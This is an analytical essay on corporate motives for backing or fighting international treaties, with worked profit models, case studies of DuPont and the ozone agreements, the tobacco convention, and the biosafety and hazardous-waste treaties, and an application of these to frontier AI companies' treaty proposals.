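A company that is deciding whether to support a treaty has to compare it with the future it expects without one. Comparing the treaty with today's profits would be a mistake, because new laws and competitors may reduce those profits anyway. The company has a financial reason to support the treaty if:

profit under the treaty > expected profit without it

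Suppose a company makes a profit of 100, and its own government may adopt a safety rule. Complying would cost 12, and foreign rivals that escape the rule would take business worth another 18, so the rule would cost the company 30 in all. A treaty would bind the rivals too, so the company would lose only the 12. If the probability of the domestic rule, p, is 0.6, the company expects:

- **without the treaty:** 100 − 0.6 × 30 = 82
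- **with the treaty:** 100 − 12 = 88

The company should support the treaty, even though the treaty leaves it worse off than it is today. The two options are equally good when p is 12/30, or 0.4. If an election cuts p to 0.3, the company expects 91 without the treaty and should oppose it, even though the treaty's text hasn't changed.

A company can't choose a treaty on its own. If its support makes the treaty 10 percentage points more likely, that support is worth a tenth of the difference between 88 and 82, or 0.6. The company would therefore make a speech but not pay for an expensive campaign. Its support may also help to produce a stricter rule than it wanted, a danger that *Breaking ranks* (Drahos, 2025), a study of American oil and gas companies, calls precipitation risk. If negotiators raised the treaty's cost from 12 to 20, the company would end up with 80, less than the 82 it would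 have had without a treaty.

Voluntary restraint may also be a cheaper way to reduce p. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1999) argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that companies can use it to deter political action when consumers find it difficult to organise. In the example, a voluntary programme that cost 5 and cut p to 0.2 would leave the company with an expected 89, slightly more than under the treaty. A company might sign something like the White House accord for this reason. The protection from state laws that OpenAI requested in 2025 would have reduced p more directly.

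### Support, hedging and silence

Meckling (2015), in *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, sorts companies' strategies by whether a rule would help or hurt the company and how much pressure for regulation the company perceives. He studied how the European Union created its market in carbon permits.

| | Low pressure for regulation | High pressure for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| The rule would hurt the company | Opposition | Hedging |
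| The rule would help the company | Non-participation | Support |

A company that hedges supports a moderate rule to avoid the risk of a costlier one. The company in the example is hedging, since it would rather have no rule. A company that expected to make 110 under the treaty would want the treaty even if p were zero. But it might say nothing while a treaty looked unlikely, because campaigning would use up political goodwill and probably achieve little. A forecaster therefore shouldn't assume that every silent company opposes the treaty.

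*How foes become allies* (Vormedal and Meckling 2023) distinguishes sincere support, from companies that would gain from a rule, from strategic support, from companies that are hedging. Vormedal and Meckling expect sincere support to be more forceful and last longer, while strategic support can quickly turn back into opposition when the politics change. To tell the two kinds apart, they use a company's assets to work out whether it would gain from the rule, then check whether it takes the same position everywhere.

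In 2009, an American bill proposed to cap greenhouse-gas emissions and let companies trade permits. Duke Energy, which relied on coal for nearly 70 per cent of its generation, supported the bill, as did several other large polluters. But their support depended on receiving many free permits, and they stayed in associations that worked against the bill behind the scenes. Duke's chief executive, Jim Rogers, had said that when a parade forms in Washington you can "jump in front of the parade and pretend it's yours". Exelon, which generated more than 90 per cent of its power from nuclear energy, expected a net gain from the bill equal to 36 per cent of its operating income. It left the US Chamber of Commerce in protest at the chamber's opposition to regulating emissions.

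The bill passed the House of Representatives but failed in the Senate, so even the two kinds of support together weren't enough. A forecaster could read Duke's support mainly as evidence that it expected some kind of regulation, and Exelon's mainly as evidence that it stood to gain from this bill. If a hedging company supports a treaty because of the threat of domestic regulation, that threat may fade before negotiators finish, and the company's support may fade with it.

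### Motives for strict rules

**A level playing field.** When Germany began to require catalytic converters in the 1980s, German carmakers lobbied for emission rules across Europe. Vormedal and Meckling explain that companies under a strict national rule may push other countries to adopt it so that their rivals bear the same costs. In the example, this motive is worth 18, which is the value of the business the company would otherwise lose to foreign rivals.

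The company gets that benefit only if its rivals obey. If there were a one-in-three chance that they would cheat and take the business anyway, the company's expected loss under the treaty would rise from 12 to 18, the same as without one. A company with this motive should therefore ask for the rule it already faces at home to apply abroad, and for reliable inspections of its competitors. If it shows little interest in verification, it probably has another motive.

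**A market for a substitute.** A limit on one product creates demand for its substitutes. DuPont is the usual example. In *There's money in the air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue that the ozone treaty gave it the chance to sell more profitable chemicals. Shell may be another example. In 1998 it left an industry group that opposed the Kyoto climate treaty. At the time, it was also promoting natural gas in countries with large coal reserves, such as India and China. Gas emits less carbon than coal, so limits on carbon could help Shell sell more gas.

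Investment in a substitute before or around the time of the endorsement is a sign that a company supports binding rules because it has a replacement to sell. Such a company may want very strict limits on the old product, but it will resist limits on the substitute.

**Higher costs for rivals.** A rule can also be profitable when it costs the company something, provided it costs competitors more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, modelled a dominant company surrounded by many small competitors. The rule raises the small companies' costs, so they produce less and the market price rises. The dominant company gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. For a small change that doesn't affect demand directly, and with the dominant company's output held constant:

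price rise = rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ [1 + d / (m × s)]

Here d measures how strongly customers cut their purchases when the price rises, s measures how strongly rivals expand production when the price rises, and m is the rivals' market share. (Economists call d and s elasticities.) If d is 1, s is 2 and the rivals have half the market, the divisor is 2. A rule that adds 10 to the rivals' cost per unit then raises the price by 5, and the dominant company profits if its own cost per unit rises by less than 5. If customers can easily do without the product, the price rises less and the rule is less attractive to the dominant company.

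Companies with this motive often have allies who want the rule for moral reasons. *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 article by the economist Yandle, describes the alliance behind laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers because the laws shut their legal competitors for the day. Yandle got the idea from reviewing proposed regulations for the federal government, where he found that industry representatives sometimes worried he would succeed in removing costly rules.

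The details of a rule can distinguish the two groups. Yandle pointed out in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that a bootlegger would support a ban on Sunday sales but not a ban on Sunday drinking. His other clues include exemptions for existing plants and rules that require a particular technology, especially if a supporter holds the patent. A company with the bootlegger's motive would favor strict rules for its competitors and light ones for itself.

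Yandle's example of the northern spotted owl shows how much a company can gain from regulation. The timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land to protect the owl, while similar restrictions closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers. Lumber prices soared, and Weyerhaeuser's quarterly profit rose by 81 per cent from a year earlier to $86.6 million. This doesn't show that Weyerhaeuser brought about the restrictions on federal land, since a company can profit from a rule it did nothing to obtain.

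A company may also want a rule that stops both it and its rivals from racing, because stopping alone would put it at a disadvantage. Suppose two developers can each race or slow down to do more safety work. The table gives the payoff to one of them, including whatever value its leaders put on avoiding a disaster.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 90 | 40 |
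| Company races | 100 | 70 |

The company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival faces the same payoffs, both race and get 70 each, although each would get 90 if both slowed down. A voluntary promise doesn't solve the problem, because each company would gain by breaking it. A binding rule can solve it if the penalty for racing is more than 10, which is what a company gains by racing while its rival slows down. A national law is enough only when all the serious competitors are in one country.

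A company with this motive should accept inspections and penalties for itself, because without enforcement it can't trust its rivals' promises. A company that wants to keep racing can also complain about its rivals, so a company's willingness to accept enforcement is a better test of the motive than its complaints. The motive disappears if the company is confident of winning. If it expected 95 from the race instead of 70, it would prefer the race to a treaty that gave it 90.

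### Motives that a mild rule can satisfy

Companies that sell in several markets save money when they can follow a single standard. Falkner (2009), in *Business and Global Climate Governance*, expects international companies to be more willing than purely national ones to support international rules, but only where the rules give them a competitive advantage. A company with this motive cares most about uniformity, though it will usually prefer the milder of two uniform rules. It will probably ask for the new rule to override existing ones. A treaty that sets only a minimum wouldn't satisfy it, because countries could still add different requirements.

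Companies can sometimes be persuaded to accept a strict rule because they want a uniform one. American carmakers lobbied in 2007 to weaken a fuel-economy target of 35 miles per gallon, but in 2011 they publicly supported 54.5 miles per gallon by 2025. California had been seeking stricter rules of its own, which 13 other states and the District of Columbia would have followed, splitting the national market in two. But General Motors and Chrysler had just needed a government rescue and were in a poor position to refuse, so uniformity wasn't necessarily the main reason.

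A company may want binding rules for **protection from liability and public anger**. Yandle thought polluters had good reason to prefer federal regulation to lawsuits, because judges were somewhat unpredictable and sometimes shut polluters down. A company that can show it followed an official standard may hope for gentler treatment in court. The clearest sign of this motive is that a company asks for compliance to limit its liability. Amodei rejected such a shield in his November proposal, so this motive is less likely to explain Anthropic's position.

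A company may want binding rules because public anger threatens its reputation. An accident at one company can damage the whole industry's reputation, and Drahos found that companies sometimes want regulation to improve the worst performers for that reason. If this is the motive, endorsements should follow accidents or hostile campaigns. A mild rule may be enough for a company that only needs to look responsible, but a company that fears an accident at a careless competitor needs a rule strict enough to change that competitor's behavior.

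### Wanting a treaty and getting one

Even a company that sincerely wants a strict treaty may not get it. Falkner accepts that business is in a privileged position because governments depend on it for investment and new technology. But he argues that companies don't control the outcome, since states keep much of their authority, campaigners can challenge companies' legitimacy, and companies disagree with one another. A rule rarely affects all companies equally, so one company's support may provoke another's opposition.

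Oye and Maxwell (1994) argue in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management* that existing regulation tends to be stable when the regulated companies benefit and the costs are spread across many other people. They call this a Stiglerian situation, after the economist George Stigler. In an Olsonian situation, named after Mancur Olson, a few companies bear the costs and the benefits are spread widely. Those companies then fight the rule harder than its many beneficiaries defend it. Compensating those companies can give them a reason to cooperate.

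The argument in Oye and Maxwell's 1993 conference paper *On Reconciling Particularistic and General Interests* suggests that the best supporters of a lasting treaty may be companies that expect to profit from it, even at the expense of consumers or new competitors. Oye and Maxwell call their optimism "perverse" because it relies on companies pursuing such private gains.

### The condition for a frontier AI company

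Outsiders don't know most of the numbers needed to apply the condition to OpenAI or Anthropic. An American law has probably become more likely since the midterm elections, but Trump could still veto one. Its cost would depend on the final text and on how many customers left for Chinese developers. The cost of a treaty is even harder to estimate, because no text exists and nobody has published a reliable figure for what a delay of, say, 90 days would cost a developer. The chance that China or the United States would cheat is also unknown. An accident could cost a company far more than any regulation, and the companies may be able to judge that risk better than outsiders.

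Amodei has asked for a binding American law before any agreement with China. That would be an odd order if his only aim were to compete with Chinese developers on equal terms, because a law binding only American companies is the outcome that costs the company 30 in the example. He may expect export controls to hold Chinese rivals back, worry more about a race among American companies, or be concerned enough about the technology to accept the cost.

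By holding back Chinese developers, export controls increase the profit that Anthropic can expect without a treaty. If China demanded looser controls as a condition of signing, Anthropic would have to give up some of that advantage. It could therefore sincerely want limits on AI and still prefer no treaty to the one that China would accept.

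## DuPont and the ozone agreements

The American chemical company DuPont is the usual example of a business whose change of position came before a treaty. It was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, blow insulating foam and clean electronics. For 12 years it resisted most limits on CFCs. In September 1986 it endorsed an international limit, and within a year governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs.

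DuPont accepted some international limit on CFCs before Montreal. Only afterward did it support the treaty's actual cuts and promise to stop making CFCs altogether. Short accounts often merge these three changes into one.

### From the first warning to the ozone hole

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in the journal *Nature* that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer screens out most of the sun's ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer would mean more skin cancer. DuPont asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for better evidence, and it helped pay for the research. According to *Du Pont*, a critical case study by the campaign group Greenpeace, the company also promised in a 1975 newspaper advertisement to stop production if "reputable evidence" showed that some of the chemicals were a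 health hazard. The promise had no deadline, and DuPont would judge the evidence itself. Countries did not agree on a treaty to limit CFCs until 12 years after the advertisement.

DuPont's customers acted before it did. Johnson Wax gave up CFC aerosols in 1975 and other consumer companies followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The United States ended most aerosol use in 1978. European governments rejected the American approach, so ICI in Britain and Atochem in France went on selling CFCs for sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe cite an estimate that DuPont and other US producers lost 20 per cent of the world market because of the American ban. DuPont then had good reason to prefer rules that also bound its foreign competitors.

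In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to regulate other uses of CFCs and eventually ban them. DuPont helped organise producers and users into the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which lobbied against the plan. The pressure soon eased anyway, because new scientific reports in 1982 and 1983 lowered the predicted ozone loss to between 2 and 4 per cent and the Reagan administration was reluctant to regulate further. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

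Governments continued to negotiate, and on 22 March 1985 they adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer but set no limits on CFCs. In May, British scientists published their discovery of the "ozone hole", a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Later that month the governing council of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) initiated a workshop on controlling CFCs, and its organisers met in London that September, as UNEP's *Report of the Steering Committee Meeting* (1985) records. DuPont did not endorse a limit until a year later.

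### Accepting a limit

In June 1986 two DuPont employees, the environmental manager Joe Steed and the atmospheric scientist Mack McFarland, began to reassess the evidence. Growing CFC sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the lost aerosol business. Steed and McFarland found that continued growth would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tested. They concluded that companies should hold production at its current level, and senior management agreed. DuPont waited for the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to announce a change of policy, then followed.

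DuPont sent its new position statement with a letter dated 26 September 1986. Joseph Glas, who ran the CFC division, still saw no immediate hazard from current emissions. But he accepted that scientists couldn't specify a safe rate of growth, and that every model predicted significant depletion if emissions rose to between three and five times their current level. DuPont therefore supported a protocol to the Vienna Convention that would limit emissions worldwide. Glas didn't say what the limit should be or when it should start. He wanted any further American regulation to be consistent with international agreements.

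Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, so the lead time was 355 days. Someone inside the company might have seen the change coming in the summer of 1986, but that would have added at most three months.

Governments were plainly preparing to negotiate when DuPont sent its letter. The UNEP workshop had met two weeks earlier, and Mansfield (1986), in *Opening Statement*, welcomed officials to the first negotiating session in Geneva about nine weeks later. But success was far from certain. A critic of the EPA, in a paper now at the Reagan Library (2024), saw "little prospect of inducing countries to join a protocol in 1987", since Europe was still using CFCs in aerosols. The State Department didn't set out its principles for a protocol until 3 November, 38 days after the letter. A forecaster could therefore have learned something from DuPont that governments had not already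 revealed: the biggest producer in the country pushing hardest for a treaty would not fight the idea of one.

### Supporting the cuts

The United States asked for a 95 per cent reduction by the end of the century. Negotiators settled on a freeze at 1986 levels from July 1990, a 20 per cent cut by June 1994 and a further 30 per cent by June 1999. On the day they adopted this schedule, DuPont was still arguing against the cuts, the treaty's main obligation, even though the treaty is sometimes seen as a victory for the company. A DuPont spokeswoman, Cathy Forte, said the cuts were unnecessary because there was "no imminent hazard to humans or the environment", according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*.

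According to Greenpeace, DuPont told Congress that year that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". Greenpeace is a hostile source, but the quotation matches both Forte's comment and the 1986 statement. It is also consistent with DuPont's support for an international limit, because the company objected to the United States acting alone.

It is harder to establish when DuPont began to support the cuts. Falkner writes in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that the leading producers declared their support for the treaty shortly after governments signed it. In December the Alliance praised the EPA's proposed rules for carrying out the 50 per cent cut, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. But DuPont was still hedging after the text was final. Maxwell and Briscoe report that its officials preferred the watered-down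 treaty to a faster phase-out under American law, and that the company continued to say in public that the science justified a limit, not an immediate reduction.

### Accepting a phase-out

On 22 February 1988 three senators challenged DuPont to honour its 1975 promise. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, repeated the promise on 4 March but wrote that the evidence did "not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. Eleven days later a panel of scientists assembled by NASA reported that the ozone layer had already thinned over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely.

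DuPont had changed its position in 20 days. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported that the company's own analysis now showed the rate of ozone destruction more than doubling over the next century under the Montreal cuts, even if countries made the cuts in half the time. DuPont at first gave no date for ending production. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Glas later set the turn of the century as the goal and urged governments to begin the treaty's review process immediately.

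Governments amended the protocol in London at the end of June 1990, agreeing to a full phase-out by 2000. The lead time therefore depends on which change of position and which agreement a forecaster chooses.

| DuPont's change of position | Date | Compared with Montreal, September 1987 | Compared with London, June 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts some international limit | 26 September 1986 | 355 days before | 45 months before |
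| Supports the treaty's cuts | Late September to December 1987 | Up to about 3 months after | About 2½ years before |
| Accepts a phase-out | 24 March 1988 | 190 days after | 27 months before |

DuPont's phase-out pledge was a useful early sign of the London agreement. Press reports cited in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) show that the head of the EPA did not call for a total ban until September 1988, after the pledge. The European Community and President Bush backed a phase-out by 2000 in March 1989. The pledge could not have predicted the Montreal agreement, because it came afterwards.

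### What DuPont stood to gain

In 1988 DuPont sold about $600 million worth of CFCs and held roughly a quarter of the world market. But CFCs made up only 2 per cent of its revenue, and Falkner notes that their profit margins were below average. The aerosol ban had left American CFC factories with too much capacity. Prices, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat for more than a decade, and DuPont had to give large customers big discounts.

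Substitutes promised better margins because they were harder to make and fewer companies could make them. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the industry expected them to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the two most common CFCs. Forte's estimate in 1987 was 2 to 5 times. The difference matters, because DuPont expected customers to buy much less. It later planned to meet up to 40 per cent of future CFC demand with HCFCs, a group of related chemicals that do less harm to ozone. If substitutes replaced 40 per cent of the old volume at m times the old price, then:

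new revenue ÷ old revenue = 0.4 × m

Revenue would fall by a fifth at twice the old price, break even at two and a half times, and double at five times. This estimate is rough because it leaves out production costs and other substitutes, but it shows that DuPont's gain was uncertain. The company could be fairly sure, though, that nobody would pay for substitutes while CFCs remained cheap and legal. Glas had complained in 1986 that neither the market nor regulation gave companies a reason to commercialise substitutes.

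The substitutes were not ready either. DuPont had published a list of promising compounds in 1980. In September 1986 it thought it could introduce alternatives in volume in about five years. A year later Forte said five to seven years. In March 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, the company still expected the main refrigerant substitute, HFC-134a, to take at least five more years, and a promising solvent for electronics had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. If DuPont had made a secret breakthrough before 1986, as European producers suspected, its estimates should have shortened.

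DuPont's serious spending on substitutes came after the treaty. Falkner reports that the company spent more than $30 million in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. Figures for earlier years conflict. Falkner puts spending on substitute research in the late 1970s at $70 million, but Forte said in 1987 that the company had spent $15 million looking for alternatives. In 1989 DuPont announced that it would begin commercial production of HFC-134a by the end of 1990, less than three years after saying it needed at least five. If negotiators had treated the industry's first estimate as fixed, they would have set too slow a schedule.

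### The American and European producers

European producers had kept their aerosol customers and had less to gain from a quick change. They accepted limits on world production only if these allowed some growth, and Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. DuPont made its support conditional on assurances from American officials that no provision would give the Europeans a competitive advantage. The producers disagreed about the treaty, so DuPont's position in 1986 did not represent the whole industry. Governments concluded the treaty despite this disagreement.

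The American and European sides later swapped positions, and DuPont defended a later deadline for ending CFCs than its German rival Hoechst. Hoechst, the largest German producer, earned only about 0.5 per cent of its revenue from CFCs and was moving into more profitable chemicals. In December 1988 it committed to a phase-out, and four months later it brought the date forward to 1995. The European Community went to London asking for a worldwide phase-out by 1997. The United States and Japan preferred 2000, and DuPont doubted that it could finish by 1997. Governments agreed on 2000. Producers on both sides of the Atlantic were also trying to protect their investment in HCFCs, and they succeeded in London, where governments set only a voluntary end date for HCFCs of 2040, or 2020 if possible.

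### Why did DuPont change its position?

Maxwell and Briscoe explain DuPont's position mainly by profit. Profit accounts for why DuPont wanted a gradual worldwide limit, which would create a market for substitutes, but not for the timing. By the late 1970s CFCs were already a poor business and DuPont knew of possible substitutes, yet it stopped researching them when the threat of regulation faded. Some people, including UNEP's former head Mostafa Tolba, have pointed to the loss of patent protection for CFCs as an explanation. But the patents had expired decades earlier, and DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents played no part.

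**The threat of American law** fits the timing better. By the summer of 1986, EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85 per cent cut would stop chlorine from accumulating in the atmosphere. Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, believed that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. In terms of the support condition, the probability of a national rule had risen, and DuPont already knew what it cost to face such a rule alone. The threat continued during the negotiations. Senators introduced bills to restrict CFCs in 1987, and in March the EPA's head told a House subcommittee that he would decide on new restrictions by May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Decision Near on Curbs Against Ozone Depletion*. Senator John Chafee asked the American negotiator, Richard Benedick, whether the bills had helped him get a strong treaty, and Benedick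 said they had.

According to Haas, scientists had more influence than either of these explanations suggests. Drawing on more than 35 interviews, he argues that an "epistemic community", a network of experts and officials who shared scientific beliefs and policy aims, changed the positions of both the American government and DuPont. The company had unusually close links to this network. McFarland was the only industry member of the NASA panel, and later DuPont testimony describes an atmospheric scientist who joined the company from a government agency in 1983 and then spent two years on loan to UNEP.

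Haas's account best fits March 1988, when DuPont changed course nine days after the panel reported. A company official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that DuPont had no need to discuss them, because it had already decided in 1986 that its future lay with substitutes. Falkner adds that the panel's findings didn't require any particular policy, and most companies that used CFCs kept resisting a phase-out. Science is also a weaker explanation for 1986, when researchers were still arguing about whether CFCs had caused the ozone hole.

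DuPont may have been trying to serve its shareholders throughout. It opposed limits until 1986, helped to shape a treaty until 1988, and then developed substitutes while continuing to sell CFCs. Each course could have been profitable as the science and the law changed. This explanation makes the reversals look less inconsistent, but it has little predictive use because almost any profitable decision would fit it.

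Technology gave DuPont influence after the treaty. Falkner points out that governments never seriously considered researching substitutes themselves, so they relied on companies to tell them how fast they could phase out CFCs. But he argues that the producers did not control the result. Electronics companies such as AT&T found ways to clean circuit boards without any CFC-like chemical, and world consumption of the solvent CFC-113 fell by more than half between 1988 and 1992. DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business before it had a substitute to sell. Congress also taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and limited HCFCs.

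The threat of American law probably best explains why DuPont changed its position in 1986, and the prospect of selling substitutes explains why it asked for a treaty instead of just fighting the EPA. New evidence then sped up the phase-out. The ozone hole contributed to much of this by alarming the public and putting pressure on both governments and companies, so some of the apparent link between DuPont's support and the treaty reflects a common cause.

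### How far the precedent applies to AI

The ozone case suggests only that when governments are already preparing to negotiate, a leading company's acceptance of an international limit can be a useful sign that a treaty may follow within about a year, even if the company still opposes deep cuts. It doesn't show that a company can start the negotiations. Governments had adopted the parent convention 18 months before DuPont endorsed a protocol to it. When OpenAI and Anthropic made their proposals in November 2026, there was no comparable convention on AI capabilities and no date for treaty talks, so the ozone case is not a reason to expect an AI treaty 355 days after 30 November.

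DuPont could also sell safer chemicals that did the same job as CFCs. If governments limit how capable AI models may become, OpenAI can't replace the lost business with an equivalent substitute. It might earn more from safer or more specialised models, but its most valuable customers may want the capabilities that the treaty restricts. CFCs made up 2% of DuPont's revenue, whereas advanced AI is nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. Google is closer to DuPont because it has other large sources of income.

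The threat of an American law is a closer parallel. But DuPont wanted a treaty partly to keep the United States from regulating alone, whereas Amodei wants the country to regulate first.

The main CFC producers were in countries that were mostly allies, and the Montreal negotiators could put off their hardest cases. They gave developing countries ten more years to comply and let the Soviet Union finish factories already under construction. China had not signed when governments adopted the treaty, and India didn't attend the conference. These concessions weakened the treaty but didn't make it ineffective, because industrialised countries used more than 80 per cent of the chemicals. An AI agreement that gave China ten extra years would be worthless to Washington, and China would be unlikely to accept one that gave the extra time to the United States.

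CFCs were also much easier to count. The industry already had a reliable system for reporting production, which DuPont had helped to develop. American officials proposed to calculate each country's consumption as:

consumption = production − exports + imports − amounts destroyed

Under the ozone agreements, a country that made 100 tonnes of CFCs, exported 30, imported 10 and destroyed 5 would have consumed 75. AI inspectors would have no unit as reliable as the tonne, because improving algorithms make computing power an unreliable measure of capability. Cheating was also less tempting than it would be with AI, since a secret CFC factory brought only extra sales of a cheap coolant.

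## Treaties concluded against industry opposition

States have concluded some treaties that the leading producers fought, although DuPont's acceptance of a limit on CFCs may have made the Montreal Protocol easier to conclude. The best-documented example is the World Health Organization's (WHO) Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. It commits states to measures such as taxing cigarettes, restricting advertising, requiring health warnings and fighting smuggling. WHO's member states adopted it unanimously on 21 May 2003, and *Fighting Tobacco Smoking* counts 168 signatories.

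### The cigarette companies' campaign

American lawsuits forced the cigarette companies to release their internal papers, so researchers know far more about their campaign against the tobacco treaty than about OpenAI's lobbying. Weishaar, Collin and colleagues (2012), in *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector*, reviewed more than 4,500 documents and found 1,366 relevant. Most of the documents they cite came from British American Tobacco, so their account covers that company most fully.

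Tobacco companies saw the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control as an "unprecedented challenge" to their freedom to do business. They told governments that it would ruin tobacco farmers, break trade rules and distract poor countries from diseases such as malaria. British American Tobacco also questioned WHO's authority to write such a treaty, although two legal analyses it had commissioned accepted that authority. The World Bank had reported in 1999 that tobacco control would benefit most economies.

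Few people trusted the tobacco companies, so the companies looked for others to make their case. The International Tobacco Growers Association, which the companies had set up, warned of disaster for farmers and called for an economic study that would have delayed the treaty talks. A BAT manager wrote in 1999 that the growers were supposed to work for the company "at extreme arms length", with BAT in the "driver's seat".

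The companies also chose which governments to try to influence. A consultancy working for Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, sorted governments into leaders, supporters, swing states and states likely to block or weaken the treaty. Weishaar and colleagues found that the German, Spanish, Turkish and Russian delegations seemed to become the most useful to the industry.

WHO had meanwhile begun to investigate the tobacco industry's earlier attempts to influence it, and a committee of independent experts reported in August 2000, two months before formal negotiations opened. The report, WHO's *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000), described the attempts as "elaborate, well financed, sophisticated, and usually invisible". According to CBS News, the committee thought it reasonable to believe that they had done significant harm. As one example, the committee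 said that Philip Morris executives had planned at a 1988 meeting in Boca Raton, Florida, to "contain, neutralise and reorient" WHO's work on tobacco. Swissinfo's *WHO takes on tobacco firms in battle against smoking* reported that the company admitted the meeting took place but denied that this was its purpose.

The investigation probably helped the treaty, because it discredited the companies just as states began negotiating. *Applying a Commercial Determinants of Health Lens* also says that exposing the industry's methods helped bring about the convention.

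### Philip Morris breaks ranks

Philip Morris publicly presented itself as broadly sympathetic to the convention, while the other big companies stayed firmly opposed. Privately, it was looking for allies who could "be more aggressive in opposing" the treaty and working with BAT and Japan Tobacco on a replacement. *Project Cerberus* (Mamudu, Hammond and Glantz, 2008) describes how the three companies tried between 1999 and 2001 to develop a worldwide voluntary code, with an independent body to audit it and an emphasis on preventing youth smoking. Mamudu and colleagues note that the marketing standards the companies announced in September 2001 did not include the independent auditor.

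Philip Morris badly needed a better reputation. In 1998 it and other cigarette makers agreed to pay American states more than $200 billion to settle lawsuits over the cost of treating smokers. Philip Morris may also have expected strict rules to hurt it less than its rivals, who would struggle to challenge an established brand like Marlboro without advertising. When it later supported a federal law on tobacco, competitors called the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". That support fits the motive of raising rivals' costs, but the company's need for a better reputation explains at least as well why it appeared to support the convention while working against it.

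On the scale used earlier for OpenAI, Philip Morris might get +1 for its public statements and −2 for its lobbying, because it tried to replace a binding treaty with a voluntary code. The gap of 3 is larger than any of OpenAI's. A forecaster who believed the company's sympathetic statements would have correctly predicted a treaty, but she could have predicted it from the May 1999 vote by WHO's members to start negotiations.

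### How negotiators kept the companies out

WHO let tobacco companies give evidence at public hearings in October 2000 but didn't give them seats at the negotiations. The exclusion was incomplete, because the International Organization for Standardization sent a former employee of Imperial Tobacco to the sessions, and the Japanese government, which owned at least half of Japan Tobacco, had its own delegation. A committee of experts recommended that WHO check its advisers for conflicts of interest, according to WHO's *Tobacco control* (2001).

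Article 5.3 of the convention extends this approach to national governments, obliging them to protect their tobacco policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". In 2008 the parties adopted guidelines that advise officials to meet the companies only when regulation requires it, and to do so openly. Not every government has followed this advice. Fooks, Smith and colleagues (2017) write in *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making* that countries differ considerably in how far they have carried out the convention as a whole.

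An AI treaty would depend more on the companies' cooperation than a tobacco treaty does. A finance ministry can raise cigarette taxes without Philip Morris's help, but inspectors would need OpenAI's help to examine a model that only OpenAI has.

### What the companies' opposition cost

The convention doesn't ban cigarettes, though *Heated tobacco products* lists a ban among the industry's fears. Some negotiators wanted the convention to take precedence over trade agreements when the two conflicted, but Russia and Turkey objected and the final text left the question open. States must ban all tobacco advertising, or only restrict it if their constitutions prevent a ban. Health warnings "should" cover half of the main faces of a packet but may cover as little as 30 per cent. A government that ignores its obligations faces no penalty.

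It is hard to say how many of these concessions the companies obtained, because several governments wanted them for their own reasons. Weishaar and colleagues concluded that the industry's arguments may not have substantially undermined the convention.

The companies had more success in some countries. After lobbying by Argentina's tobacco industry, two resolutions ruled out any treaty that would regulate tobacco production and consumption in the country. Argentina signed the convention in 2003 but had not ratified it when Weishaar and colleagues published their study in 2012. Poorer countries have also found it harder to pass the necessary laws. In 2014 the least developed countries had put 45 per cent of the recommended policies into law, compared with 70 per cent in rich countries, according to *Identifying misleading corporate narratives*.

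### Modified crops and hazardous waste

States adopted the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which covers trade in living genetically modified organisms, in January 2000. Before an exporter first ships a modified seed for planting, the importing country can assess the risks and refuse it, even if the science is uncertain. Biotechnology companies such as Monsanto feared that countries would use the protocol to block trade. So did the Miami Group of the United States, Canada, Argentina, Australia, Chile and Uruguay, whose members grew nearly all of the world's modified crops.

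The Miami Group stopped an agreement at Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999. Most developing countries wanted a strict protocol, as did the European Union, where many consumers distrusted modified food, and environmental groups campaigned for one. Eleven months later the Miami Group accepted a compromise. The protocol's main procedure, which requires the importing country's consent, doesn't cover grain for food, animal feed or processing, which made up most of the trade. Exporters of this grain only have to state that a shipment "may contain" modified organisms. The protocol also leaves its relationship with trade law unclear, as the tobacco convention does.

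The Basel Convention of 1989 let countries export hazardous waste if the receiving country agreed. Many developing countries thought this was too weak, because an exporter could buy consent from a poor government or label the waste as material for recycling. In 1995, with support from Greenpeace and the Nordic countries, they persuaded the parties to adopt an amendment banning exports of hazardous waste from richer countries to poorer ones. Scrap dealers, recyclers and the International Chamber of Commerce objected that the ban would cut off a legitimate trade in raw materials.

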